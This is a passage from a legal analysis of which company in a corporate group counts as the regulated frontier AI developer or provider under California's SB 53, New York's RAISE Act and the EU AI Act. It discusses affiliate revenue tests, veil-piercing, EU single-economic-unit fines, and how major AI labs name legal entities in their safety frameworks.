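Suppose that, in a restructuring within a group, ParentCo has LabCo assign its model to ProductCo and then dissolves LabCo. New York's old rule would have made ProductCo the large developer. The current definitions depend on who trained the model, and the only company that did so has been dissolved. Delaware keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for three years so that others can sue it, but this helps only with past breaches, and LabCo may have no money left.

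The state could still argue that ProductCo is a mere continuation of LabCo, that ParentCo initiated the training, and, in New York, that the companies acted in concert. The gap would also close once the group trained its next frontier model, because whichever company then employed the researchers would be a frontier developer. To avoid the law permanently, the group would need a new company for every model, and a parent that kept setting up new labs would find it very hard to deny that it initiated the training.

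### A lab that leaves its group in June

Suppose ParentCo sells all its shares in LabCo on 30 June 2027 to many investors, none of whom controls LabCo. The group, including LabCo, had revenues of $3 billion in 2026 and $1.5 billion in the first half of 2027. LabCo's own revenue was $40 million in 2026 and $60 million in 2027, half of it earned after the sale.

Until the sale, LabCo is a large frontier developer because of the group's 2026 revenue. Its status from 1 July is unclear. Both acts count the revenue of the developer "together with its affiliates" in the preceding calendar year, but don't specify the date for determining who those affiliates are. If the phrase means LabCo's current affiliates, it has none after the sale, and only its own $40 million from 2026 counts. If it means the affiliates LabCo had during the year being measured, the $3 billion still counts.

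The difference grows in January 2028, when 2027 becomes the preceding year. LabCo belonged to the group for the first half of 2027. Even if the group's revenue counts only up to the sale, the group's $1.5 billion and the $30 million that LabCo earned on its own in the second half add up to $1.53 billion. LabCo would therefore stay in the stricter class for another year.

| Period | Counting LabCo's present affiliates | Counting its affiliates during the measured year |
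|---|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | Large ($3 billion) | Large ($3 billion) |
| July to December 2027 | Not large ($40 million) | Large ($3 billion) |
| 2028 | Not large ($60 million) | Large (at least $1.53 billion) |
| 2029 | Not large, if its 2028 revenue is at most $500 million | Same |

The first reading is probably better. "Its affiliates" most naturally means the affiliates a company has now. The revenue test was also meant to put the heavier duties on labs with more resources, and LabCo can't draw on ParentCo's money after June. The second reading has some support from the past tense in "had" and from the convenience of a class that changes only on 1 January.

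A federal rule on small businesses supports this reading. The Small Business Administration counts the receipts of a firm's affiliates when it decides whether the firm is small enough for certain government contracts. It excludes a former affiliate's receipts for the whole measuring period if the affiliation ended before the date of the test, and includes a new affiliate's receipts for the whole period. Neither state act has an equivalent rule, though New York's regulator could write one.

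Counting current affiliates' revenue can also make a lab a large developer as soon as it is acquired. If a group with $3 billion in revenue bought a small independent lab, the lab would need a published framework on the day the purchase closed, because neither act sets a grace period. An amended print of the original New York bill, on the State Senate's site, gave a newly qualifying large developer 90 days to hire an auditor and tell employees about their rights, but no extra time for its safety protocol.

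LabCo remains liable for breaches it committed before it was sold. If it failed to publish a framework in April 2027, it is still liable for the penalty because it was a large frontier developer at the time. ParentCo may also remain a large frontier developer after the sale. If it ordered the training run, it still counts as having "initiated" the training, and it has revenues of $3 billion. It could reasonably argue that it has no frontier models left for a framework to cover.

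The sale would also appear in New York's filings if LabCo remained a large developer. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a beneficial stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the previous five years, including in its predecessors. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 percent and the list covers only current owners.

### The clause on corporate formalities

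An early version of the RAISE Act let courts hold a developer's affiliates liable. The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March 2025, required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and impose joint and several liability on affiliated companies, so the state could collect the whole amount from any one of them. This applied if a court found that the affiliates had taken steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" when setting up their corporate structure, and that the structure would frustrate recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief.

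Suppose LabCo owes $7 million in penalties and has $2 million in the bank because ParentCo arranged for all the group's income to go elsewhere. Under the clause, the court would have had to order ParentCo to pay if it found that ParentCo did this to avoid liability and without reasonable justification. If LabCo had $50 million, the clause would not have applied, whatever ParentCo's motives, because the state could collect from LabCo.

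The clause was about who pays. It would not have made ParentCo a developer or solved the problem of a training run split between two sister companies.

The clause was still in the bill after the first round of amendments, but the second round removed it. It is not in the "B" print, which the legislature passed on 12 June 2025, so it was removed before Hochul's negotiations over the bill began. The second round also removed a clause that would have voided contracts shifting liability to a developer's customers. Best Law Firms' summary describes both clauses as part of the law, alongside the lower penalties from the 2026 amendment. No version of the bill contained both clauses and those penalties, and neither clause was ever in force.

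New York's drafters almost certainly took the clause from California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which has nearly identical wording. New York's version also mentions recovering "damages", although the bill gave the attorney general only penalties and court orders. SB 1047 allowed damages, including punitive damages, for harms that could run into billions of dollars. A lab that could afford a $139 million training run might still have been unable to pay such damages, so a claim on its parent would have been valuable.

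SB 53 has no such clause. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation gives a group much less reason to hide money from the state. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same drafters, defined "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 left that definition out, which strengthens the argument that California's legislature chose not to treat cooperating companies as one developer.

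When New York's legislature removed the clause on affiliates, it added one that helps defendants. The version Hochul first signed let a large developer argue that another person or entity was responsible for a critical harm or for "a violation of this article". The current text, in the New York State Senate's section 1427, allows that argument only for harm from a catastrophic risk or a safety incident, so LabCo can't use it to blame ProductCo for a missing report.

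### What a state must prove to reach the parent

Without a special clause, the states must rely on ordinary company law. Albert's *The New York LLC Act at Twenty* calls limited liability a hallmark of the corporate form. Shareholders generally aren't liable for their company's debts. The exception is when a court pierces the corporate veil, and each state has its own test for that.

*New York* requires that the parent dominated the subsidiary in the transaction at issue and used that domination to commit a fraud or another wrong that caused the injury. *Bastone v Exos Fin LLC* (2025), a ruling by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, repeats an earlier description of this test as a "heavy burden". HGAR's *LLCs and Corporations* reports a ruling that New York law generally disfavours piercing. However, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove fraud. Corporate Direct's *Piercing the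 Corporate Veil New York* cites a 1991 federal appeals court ruling that it was wrong to tell a jury otherwise.

Corporate Direct also lists the factors that New York courts use to assess domination, including too little capital, missing board elections and records, shared officers and offices, and dealings that aren't at arm's length. Many well-run groups share officers and offices, so sharing them is weak evidence of domination on its own.

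Two decisions by New York's highest court show how much the second requirement matters. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man had divided a taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this alone didn't make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. In *Morris* (1993), state tax officials tried to make the man who ran a company pay the tax on two boats the company had bought. They lost because they hadn't shown that he used his control to commit a wrong. A state trying to collect an AI penalty from ParentCo would face the same difficulty.

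*California* courts ask whether the two companies have such a unity of interest and ownership that they aren't really separate, and whether it would be inequitable to hold only the subsidiary liable. In *Sonora Diamond* (2000), a California appeals court called piercing the corporate veil an extreme remedy and required some conduct amounting to bad faith, not just trouble in collecting a debt. California courts are somewhat more open than New York's to treating sister companies as a single enterprise. That might let the state collect from ProductCo, but the state would still have to show an inequitable result.

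*Delaware* matters because so many American companies are incorporated there, and courts elsewhere often apply the law of the state of incorporation. Its courts ask whether parent and subsidiary operated as a single economic entity and whether there is an overall element of injustice. The injustice has to come from misuse of the corporate form, so LabCo's failure to publish a framework wouldn't count. The state would need evidence of such misuse, for example that ParentCo emptied LabCo's accounts once an investigation began. The *Bastone* ruling quotes an appeals court's view that Delaware's standard is "not materially different" from New York's.

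Piercing the corporate veil is difficult but not rare. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 reported American cases, Robert Thompson, a law professor, found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent, and slightly less often when the shareholder was another company. These were cases that somebody thought worth litigating, and many involved small firms with poor records, so the rate is probably much lower for a large AI group with good lawyers.

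The dropped clause would have been easier to satisfy than any of these tests. The state would have had to prove that the group meant to avoid liability, which is hard, but it would not have had to prove that ParentCo dominated LabCo or mixed the two companies' money.

The state has two other routes that don't require piercing the corporate veil. Under voidable transfer laws in both California and New York, a creditor can undo a transfer if the company made it to keep assets from its creditors, or if the company couldn't pay its debts and got too little in return. If LabCo gave its model to ProductCo for a dollar just before a penalty, the state could ask a court to reverse the transfer or make ProductCo pay the model's value.

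The other route is to treat ParentCo as a developer in its own right because it initiated the training. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about polluted land, the US Supreme Court separated a parent's liability for its subsidiary from its liability for its own acts. A parent that itself ran the polluting plant was directly liable as an operator, whether or not the corporate veil could be pierced. But the court also presumed that people who hold posts in both companies are acting for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. Approval of the training run by a ParentCo chief executive who also sat on LabCo's board would therefore be weak evidence against ParentCo. An order from a ParentCo manager with no post at LabCo would be much stronger evidence.

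### The EU's "undertaking"

EU competition law applies to undertakings, or economic units, so regulators don't have to prove that anyone abused the corporate form. If a parent has decisive influence over how a subsidiary behaves in the market, the two are one undertaking, and the Commission can fine the parent for the subsidiary's cartel even if the parent knew nothing about it. The Commission can presume that influence if the parent wholly owns the subsidiary, as in *Akzo Nobel*. The maximum fine is 10 percent of the whole undertaking's turnover.

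It is unclear how much of this applies to general-purpose AI models. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), the Commission may fine providers up to 3 percent of "their annual total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year", or €15 million if that is higher. The article doesn't contain the word "undertaking", whereas the percentages in Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, apply "if the offender is an undertaking" (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's copy).

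Suppose the provider, LabCo, has a turnover of €40 million and belongs to a group with a turnover of €3 billion. Three percent of LabCo's turnover is only €1.2 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million if only its own turnover counted. If the group's turnover counted, the maximum would be €90 million, which is three percent of €3 billion.

The Court of Justice has ruled on similar questions under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) concerned a €14.5 million fine on a German property company for keeping tenants' data. The court held that the competition-law concept of an undertaking is relevant to the maximum fine, but not to who is responsible for the infringement. In *ILVA* (2025), Danish prosecutors had sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner against a furniture chain, based on its whole group's turnover. The trial court had considered the chain alone and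 imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice confirmed that the maximum depends on the undertaking's turnover, and added that the fine itself must also reflect the real economic capacity of the company fined, which can depend on its group.

These rulings help the Commission less than they seem to. The GDPR's article on fines uses the word "undertaking", and a GDPR recital refers to competition law to define it, but Article 101 of the AI Act has neither the word nor such a recital. Like the GDPR, though, Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a maximum of €15 million may not deter a company that belongs to a much richer group.

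The Commission has already gone further under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for the largest platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined X €120 million. It was addressed to X's Irish company, two American parent companies and Elon Musk, and calls them collectively "the provider of X". *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the Commission's reasoning that a provider can be several legal entities that form "a single economic unit", or even those entities and a controlling shareholder. The Commission took the presumption about wholly owned subsidiaries from competition cases.

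By the same reasoning, LabCo, ProductCo and ParentCo could together be the provider of LabCo's model, and the Commission could fine ParentCo directly. Counting the turnover of every business with the same owner when setting the fine would go beyond that reasoning. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025), the Commission didn't base X's fine on the revenues of Musk's wider business empire.

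The companies and Musk challenged the decision in February 2026 in three separate cases, listed in heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* (2026). According to the summary in EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), one of the parent companies argues that "provider" doesn't cover everyone linked to a provider through shares. It also argues that the Commission can't borrow the single-unit doctrine without a mandate from the legislature, at least where nobody has misused the corporate form. A ruling on those points would be the best available guide to Article 101.

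Even if the Commission wins, it will have less room under the AI Act to treat a parent company as the provider. The Digital Services Act doesn't define "provider", but under the AI Act a provider must develop a model or commission one. The wording of the amended Article 75 also implies that one undertaking can contain several providers.

The Commission's procedural rules don't settle the matter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the regulation, the Commission sends preliminary findings to "the provider". The regulation doesn't mention parents, group turnover or successors, and it uses the word "undertakings" only for outside advisers and the provider's competitors. In any case, rules of procedure could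 hardly widen the class of companies that the AI Act allows the Commission to fine.

On the present text, the Commission can probably fine ParentCo only if ParentCo is itself the provider, for example because it commissioned the model. It is less clear whether the Commission can use the group's turnover to set LabCo's maximum fine. The word "their" suggests the provider's own turnover, and courts tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, but the Commission will probably argue for the group's. Even if it loses, it could consider the group's wealth when choosing a fine below €15 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* notes that the Act gives the Commission less detailed criteria for these fines than for those on AI systems, which makes the amounts harder to predict.

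Even if the Commission establishes that the maximum fine depends on group turnover, a spin-off could lower it. In *Kendrion* (2013), a cartel case, a Dutch parent had sold its subsidiary before the Commission's decision. The 10 percent limit therefore applied to each company separately, leaving the former subsidiary liable for €2.2 million and the parent for €34 million. If LabCo left its group in June 2027 and the Commission fined it in 2028, LabCo could likewise insist that the maximum be based on its own turnover. In a competition case, the Commission could still fine ParentCo for the years when it controlled LabCo, but it might not be able to do so under the AI Act.

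A group that restructures is unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, counted from the day the conduct ended if it was continuous. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years, and time spent in court doesn't count. But the limit refers to conduct "carried out by that provider", so a company that takes over LabCo's model could argue that it isn't liable for anything LabCo did before the takeover. X.AI Holdings raises a similar objection in its own case, saying the Commission fined it for a period before it existed.

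## Which company the developers name in their published frameworks and filings

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, but neither requires the framework to give the developer's legal name, so a developer can comply using its brand name. OpenAI and xAI have nevertheless named specific legal entities, while Microsoft refers to itself only as "Microsoft".

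### OpenAI's two companies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying with SB 53 "for covered models in the United States", and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of the group's systemic-risk models in the EU. OpenAI (2026) introduced the framework on 28 May. It is both the framework that SB 53 requires and a public summary of the one OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps providers show they meet the AI Act's duties.

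OpCo is a plausible choice for the frontier developer under California's SB 53. If it employs the researchers and runs the training, it is a frontier developer on any reading of the law. But OpenAI says which company is responsible for compliance, not which one trains the models, and a group can assign compliance to any of its companies without changing who counts as a developer. If a company above OpCo in the group ordered a training run, that company is probably a frontier developer too.

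The statement is stronger evidence against OpCo than for its parent. California's rules of evidence generally let the state use a party's own statements against it, so OpCo would struggle to deny that SB 53 applies to it. But a sentence about OpCo wouldn't prove that the parent had no part in the training.

OpenAI also presents material changes to its safety policy to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, its controlling non-profit. This shows that the Foundation supervises safety policy, but not that it orders training runs.

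OpenAI's choice of its Irish company for the EU is easier to dispute. As with ParentCo's Irish subsidiary, the company is probably the provider only if it developed the models or genuinely commissioned them. Its directors oversee systemic risk and receive material changes to the framework, which suggests it is more than a sales office. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the framework who ordered the models or paid for them. Which company counts as the provider could affect the size of a fine if the maximum depends on the provider's own turnover.

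The framework covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them and systemic-risk models as the AI Act defines them. It therefore includes some models for which only OpenAI Ireland has duties. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, doesn't depend on compute thresholds, so it can also cover a smaller model with dangerous abilities.

### xAI before and after the SpaceX merger

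In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) called itself only "xAI" and said the framework complied with SB 53. Five weeks later, Elon Musk announced that xAI would merge with SpaceX, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The next version of the framework, dated 30 June 2026, identifies the company as xAI LLC and mentions neither SpaceX nor SB 53 (xAI, 2026).

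If xAI LLC trains the Grok models, it is the right company to name, and SpaceX can be left out unless its executives now order the training runs. The framework doesn't show who orders them, because it describes safety procedures. Whoever orders them, SpaceX's revenue counts toward the $500 million test as long as SpaceX controls xAI LLC.

xAI's June framework doesn't mention SB 53, but that probably doesn't mean xAI thinks the law has stopped applying. Neither California nor New York requires a framework to cite its statute, and xAI still promises to report incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. The June version takes much of its vocabulary from the EU code instead, and it is harder to check against California's law because xAI dropped the definition of catastrophic risk that it had quoted from SB 53 in December.

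The December version of the framework covered "xAI's AI models, such as Grok", and the June version covered "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok". Neither wording clearly includes the large coding model that Cursor announced it was training with SpaceXAI. If xAI LLC performs the training and the run exceeds 10^26 operations, SB 53 requires xAI LLC's framework to cover that model, whatever brand it carries. If another SpaceX company performs the training, that company would need its own framework.

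### Frameworks under a trade name

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) doesn't define "Microsoft", so it is unclear whether the framework would cover a model trained by a subsidiary such as LinkedIn or GitHub. In annual reports, listed companies usually define their name to include their subsidiaries.

Microsoft's framework is more precise about which models it covers. Microsoft tests for early signs of dangerous capabilities in any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. It also runs these tests when it fine-tunes its own or another company's model with more than a third of the base model's compute. If it doesn't know how much compute another company used, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations. Microsoft added the fine-tuning rule in February 2026, when it brought the framework's scope into line with the new laws.

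The fractions match the Commission guidelines, although Microsoft also applies them to its own base models. The framework is compatible with either accepting or rejecting the cumulative reading of the state laws, under which any fine-tuning of a frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. If Microsoft adds 10^25 operations to another lab's 2 × 10^26 model, it adds 5 percent of the original compute, so the fine-tuning rule doesn't require a test. But if the cumulative reading is right, the resulting model is within the scope of state law, and Microsoft's general rule requires the test anyway.

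The scope section of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "Google" and to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", not to a compute threshold. Google LLC is the main operating company, Alphabet is its listed parent, and DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British subsidiary whose researchers work on Gemini. More than one of them could count as the developer under the state laws, depending on who ordered a training run and whose staff carried it out. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, apart from some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses later versions only if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine its earlier judgement about risk.

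Using a trade name matters less when a company does everything through its main corporation. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers to "Meta" in its rules on scope and accountability, and gives the Chief AI Officer authority over deployment, subject to oversight by Meta's board. If Meta Platforms, Inc., the listed parent, also employs the researchers and buys the computing power, it is the frontier developer, and using its full legal name would add little.

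Meta released this version of its framework on 8 April 2026, alongside *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta plans to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or significantly updates an old one. One trigger for a report is a substantial increase over the "cumulative computing resources" used for the last model version it reported on. Like the state definitions, this measure adds together the compute from successive stages of training.

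Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to outline its plans under SB 53, on 19 December 2025. In the announcement, Anthropic refers to "frontier AI developers like ourselves" and says the new framework covers "our frontier models". It keeps this framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Anthropic accepts in the announcement that it is a frontier developer, but doesn't distinguish between the American company (Anthropic, PBC) and its subsidiaries. One subsidiary, an Irish company, contracts with European users, so the question about OpenAI's EU provider could also arise for Anthropic.

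Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, more than seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so that version can't show how Amazon interprets the act.

| Document | Date | Company identified | Subsidiaries or sister companies | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement of its framework | 19 December 2025 | "Anthropic"; no legal entity | None named | Its frontier models |
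| xAI, December version | 30 December 2025 | "xAI"; no legal entity | None named | Its AI models, such as Grok |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | "Microsoft"; no legal entity | None named | Models within the EU, California or New York rules, and models it fine-tunes with more than a third of the base compute |
| Meta, scope and accountability rules | 8 April 2026 | "Meta"; no legal entity | None named | "Frontier AI" that could contribute to catastrophic outcomes |
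| Google, scope section | 17 April 2026 | "Google"; no legal entity | None named | Frontier models whose capabilities could create severe risks |
| OpenAI | 28 May 2026 | OpenAI OpCo LLC for SB 53; OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU | One company for each law | Frontier models under SB 53 and systemic-risk models under the AI Act |
| xAI, June version | 30 June 2026 | xAI LLC | None named | Its frontier models, such as Grok |

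### Signatories and providers in the EU

The European Commission's first list of the Code of Practice's signatories, in August 2025, used familiar names such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. The name "OpenAI" doesn't show whether the American or the Irish company made the commitments, but OpenAI's framework makes the Irish company responsible for complying with the code.

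Whether a company signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't affect whether it is a provider under the AI Act. If ParentCo signs for its whole group but LabCo develops and releases the model, LabCo is still the provider. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance in some other way, but the Act otherwise treats it like any other developer.

The documents that the Act itself requires from providers should be better evidence. The Commission's template for the public summary of training data has fields for the name and contact details of the provider and of any authorised representative. Only a provider outside the EU needs a representative, so a group that lists its Irish company as the representative is treating one of its non-EU companies as the provider. If OpenAI follows its own framework, it should name OpenAI Ireland as the provider and leave the representative's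 field empty.

The code's documentation form also has a field for the provider's legal name, but the public may never see the form because it is mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the public record for these models may stay incomplete until then.

### New York's disclosure statement

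In New York, a large frontier developer will have to file a disclosure statement that gives its identity and every name under which it does business. If xAI LLC is the developer and also trades as SpaceXAI, it must list both names. The statement must also give the addresses of the developer's main place of business and each office in the state, and the details of three contact people.

The developer must file a new statement every two years and also whenever the reported information materially changes. If LabCo files on 15 December 2026 and a new parent buys it in March 2027, LabCo must file again after the purchase rather than wait until December 2028. The act doesn't specify how many days it has to do so. A merger like the one between xAI and SpaceX would almost certainly require a new statement.

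The New York State Senate's text sets two overlapping thresholds for disclosing owners: 5 percent for private companies and 50 percent for publicly traded ones. Each applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is that kind of company, so both apply to a private subsidiary of a publicly traded company.

xAI may be an example. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, reported in May on the document SpaceX had filed before a planned sale of shares to the public. If SpaceX's shares are publicly traded when xAI LLC files, xAI LLC is a closely held company with a listed parent. The 50 percent rule is probably the one that applies, because the words about a listed parent would otherwise do nothing for a wholly owned subsidiary. The regulator can settle this in its instructions, since the act lets it decide what the statement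 must contain.

The 50 percent rule reveals little about who controls a listed developer. The developer wouldn't have to name a shareholder with 43.3 percent, the stake that gave Alcatel control in the *Lynch* case.

The 5 percent rule is much more informative. Based on October 2025 figures, a privately held OpenAI would have to list Microsoft, with about 27 percent, and the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent. But they hold their shares in OpenAI Group PBC, while the framework names OpCo. The list must cover those who "beneficially own" a stake in the developer, a phrase the act doesn't define. Beneficial ownership ordinarily includes ownership through another company, so OpCo should look beyond its immediate parent. Otherwise it could list a single holding company without naming the investors behind it.

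### Which company in the group should file

The act requires the large frontier developer to file, not the group. If ParentCo ordered a run and LabCo carried it out, both may be large frontier developers, and each would then have to file. ProductCo wouldn't have to file merely because it sells the model, even if it is the only company in the group with an office in New York.

Groups have a financial reason to file only once. Large frontier developers pay the state's costs of administering the act in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't specify what the shares depend on. Suppose the costs are $10 million, the regulator divides them equally and nine other developers have filed. A group with one filing pays $1 million. If it files for both ParentCo and LabCo, there are 11 filings and the group pays about $1.8 million. Shares based on group revenue would remove this incentive, so long as the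 regulator counted each group once.

Public announcements have given little guidance on corporate groups. *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) notes that when Governor Hochul described the registration plans in September, she didn't identify the developers that would have to register or the amounts they would owe. Large frontier developers must register through the state's portal by 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic, again by trade name, among those that must do so. It describes the revenue test as covering companies with more than $500 million, without mentioning affiliates.

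The regulator must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The act doesn't require the list to include their owners, but it excludes only contact details, so the regulator could probably publish the owners too. A company on the list will have either considered itself a large frontier developer or filed as a precaution. It will be harder to tell why a company is missing, since it may have too little revenue, have no frontier model in New York, or believe that a sister company's filing is enough.

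A group that files through the wrong company could face penalties. Suppose ProductCo registers on time as the developer of LabCo's model and LabCo files nothing. LabCo would still be operating without a statement of its own, and at $1,000 a day, its penalty for January to March 2027 could reach $90,000. LabCo could argue that the regulator already had the information it needed. The regulator must give notice and hold a hearing before it imposes a penalty, so it would probably ask for a corrected filing first. ProductCo might also face a penalty for submitting false information, because it wrongly described itself as the developer.

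### Enforcement

New York can't bring a case under the current RAISE Act until January. EconoTimes reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's office, will lead the new enforcement unit and that hiring is under way. Marc Gilman, the regulator's first full-time hire, is in charge of implementing the act. Chip Dispatch reports that a spokesperson declined to give specifics about what the state would do if companies fail to register.

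California's attorney general has been able to sue since 1 January 2026. A lawsuit must name a legal entity as the defendant, so if a framework is published under the name "Google" or "Microsoft", the state would have to establish which company trained the model or initiated its training. The attorney general can investigate before suing, and employment records, chip contracts and minutes of meetings about a training run would be much better evidence than the framework. The state could also sue several companies in a group and let the court decide which is the developer.

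The Commission took a similar approach when it fined X's companies and Musk together as one provider. If X.AI Holdings' challenge to that decision fails, OpenAI could find it harder to limit responsibility in the EU to its Irish company, although the AI Act's narrower definition of a provider would still give OpenAI a good argument.
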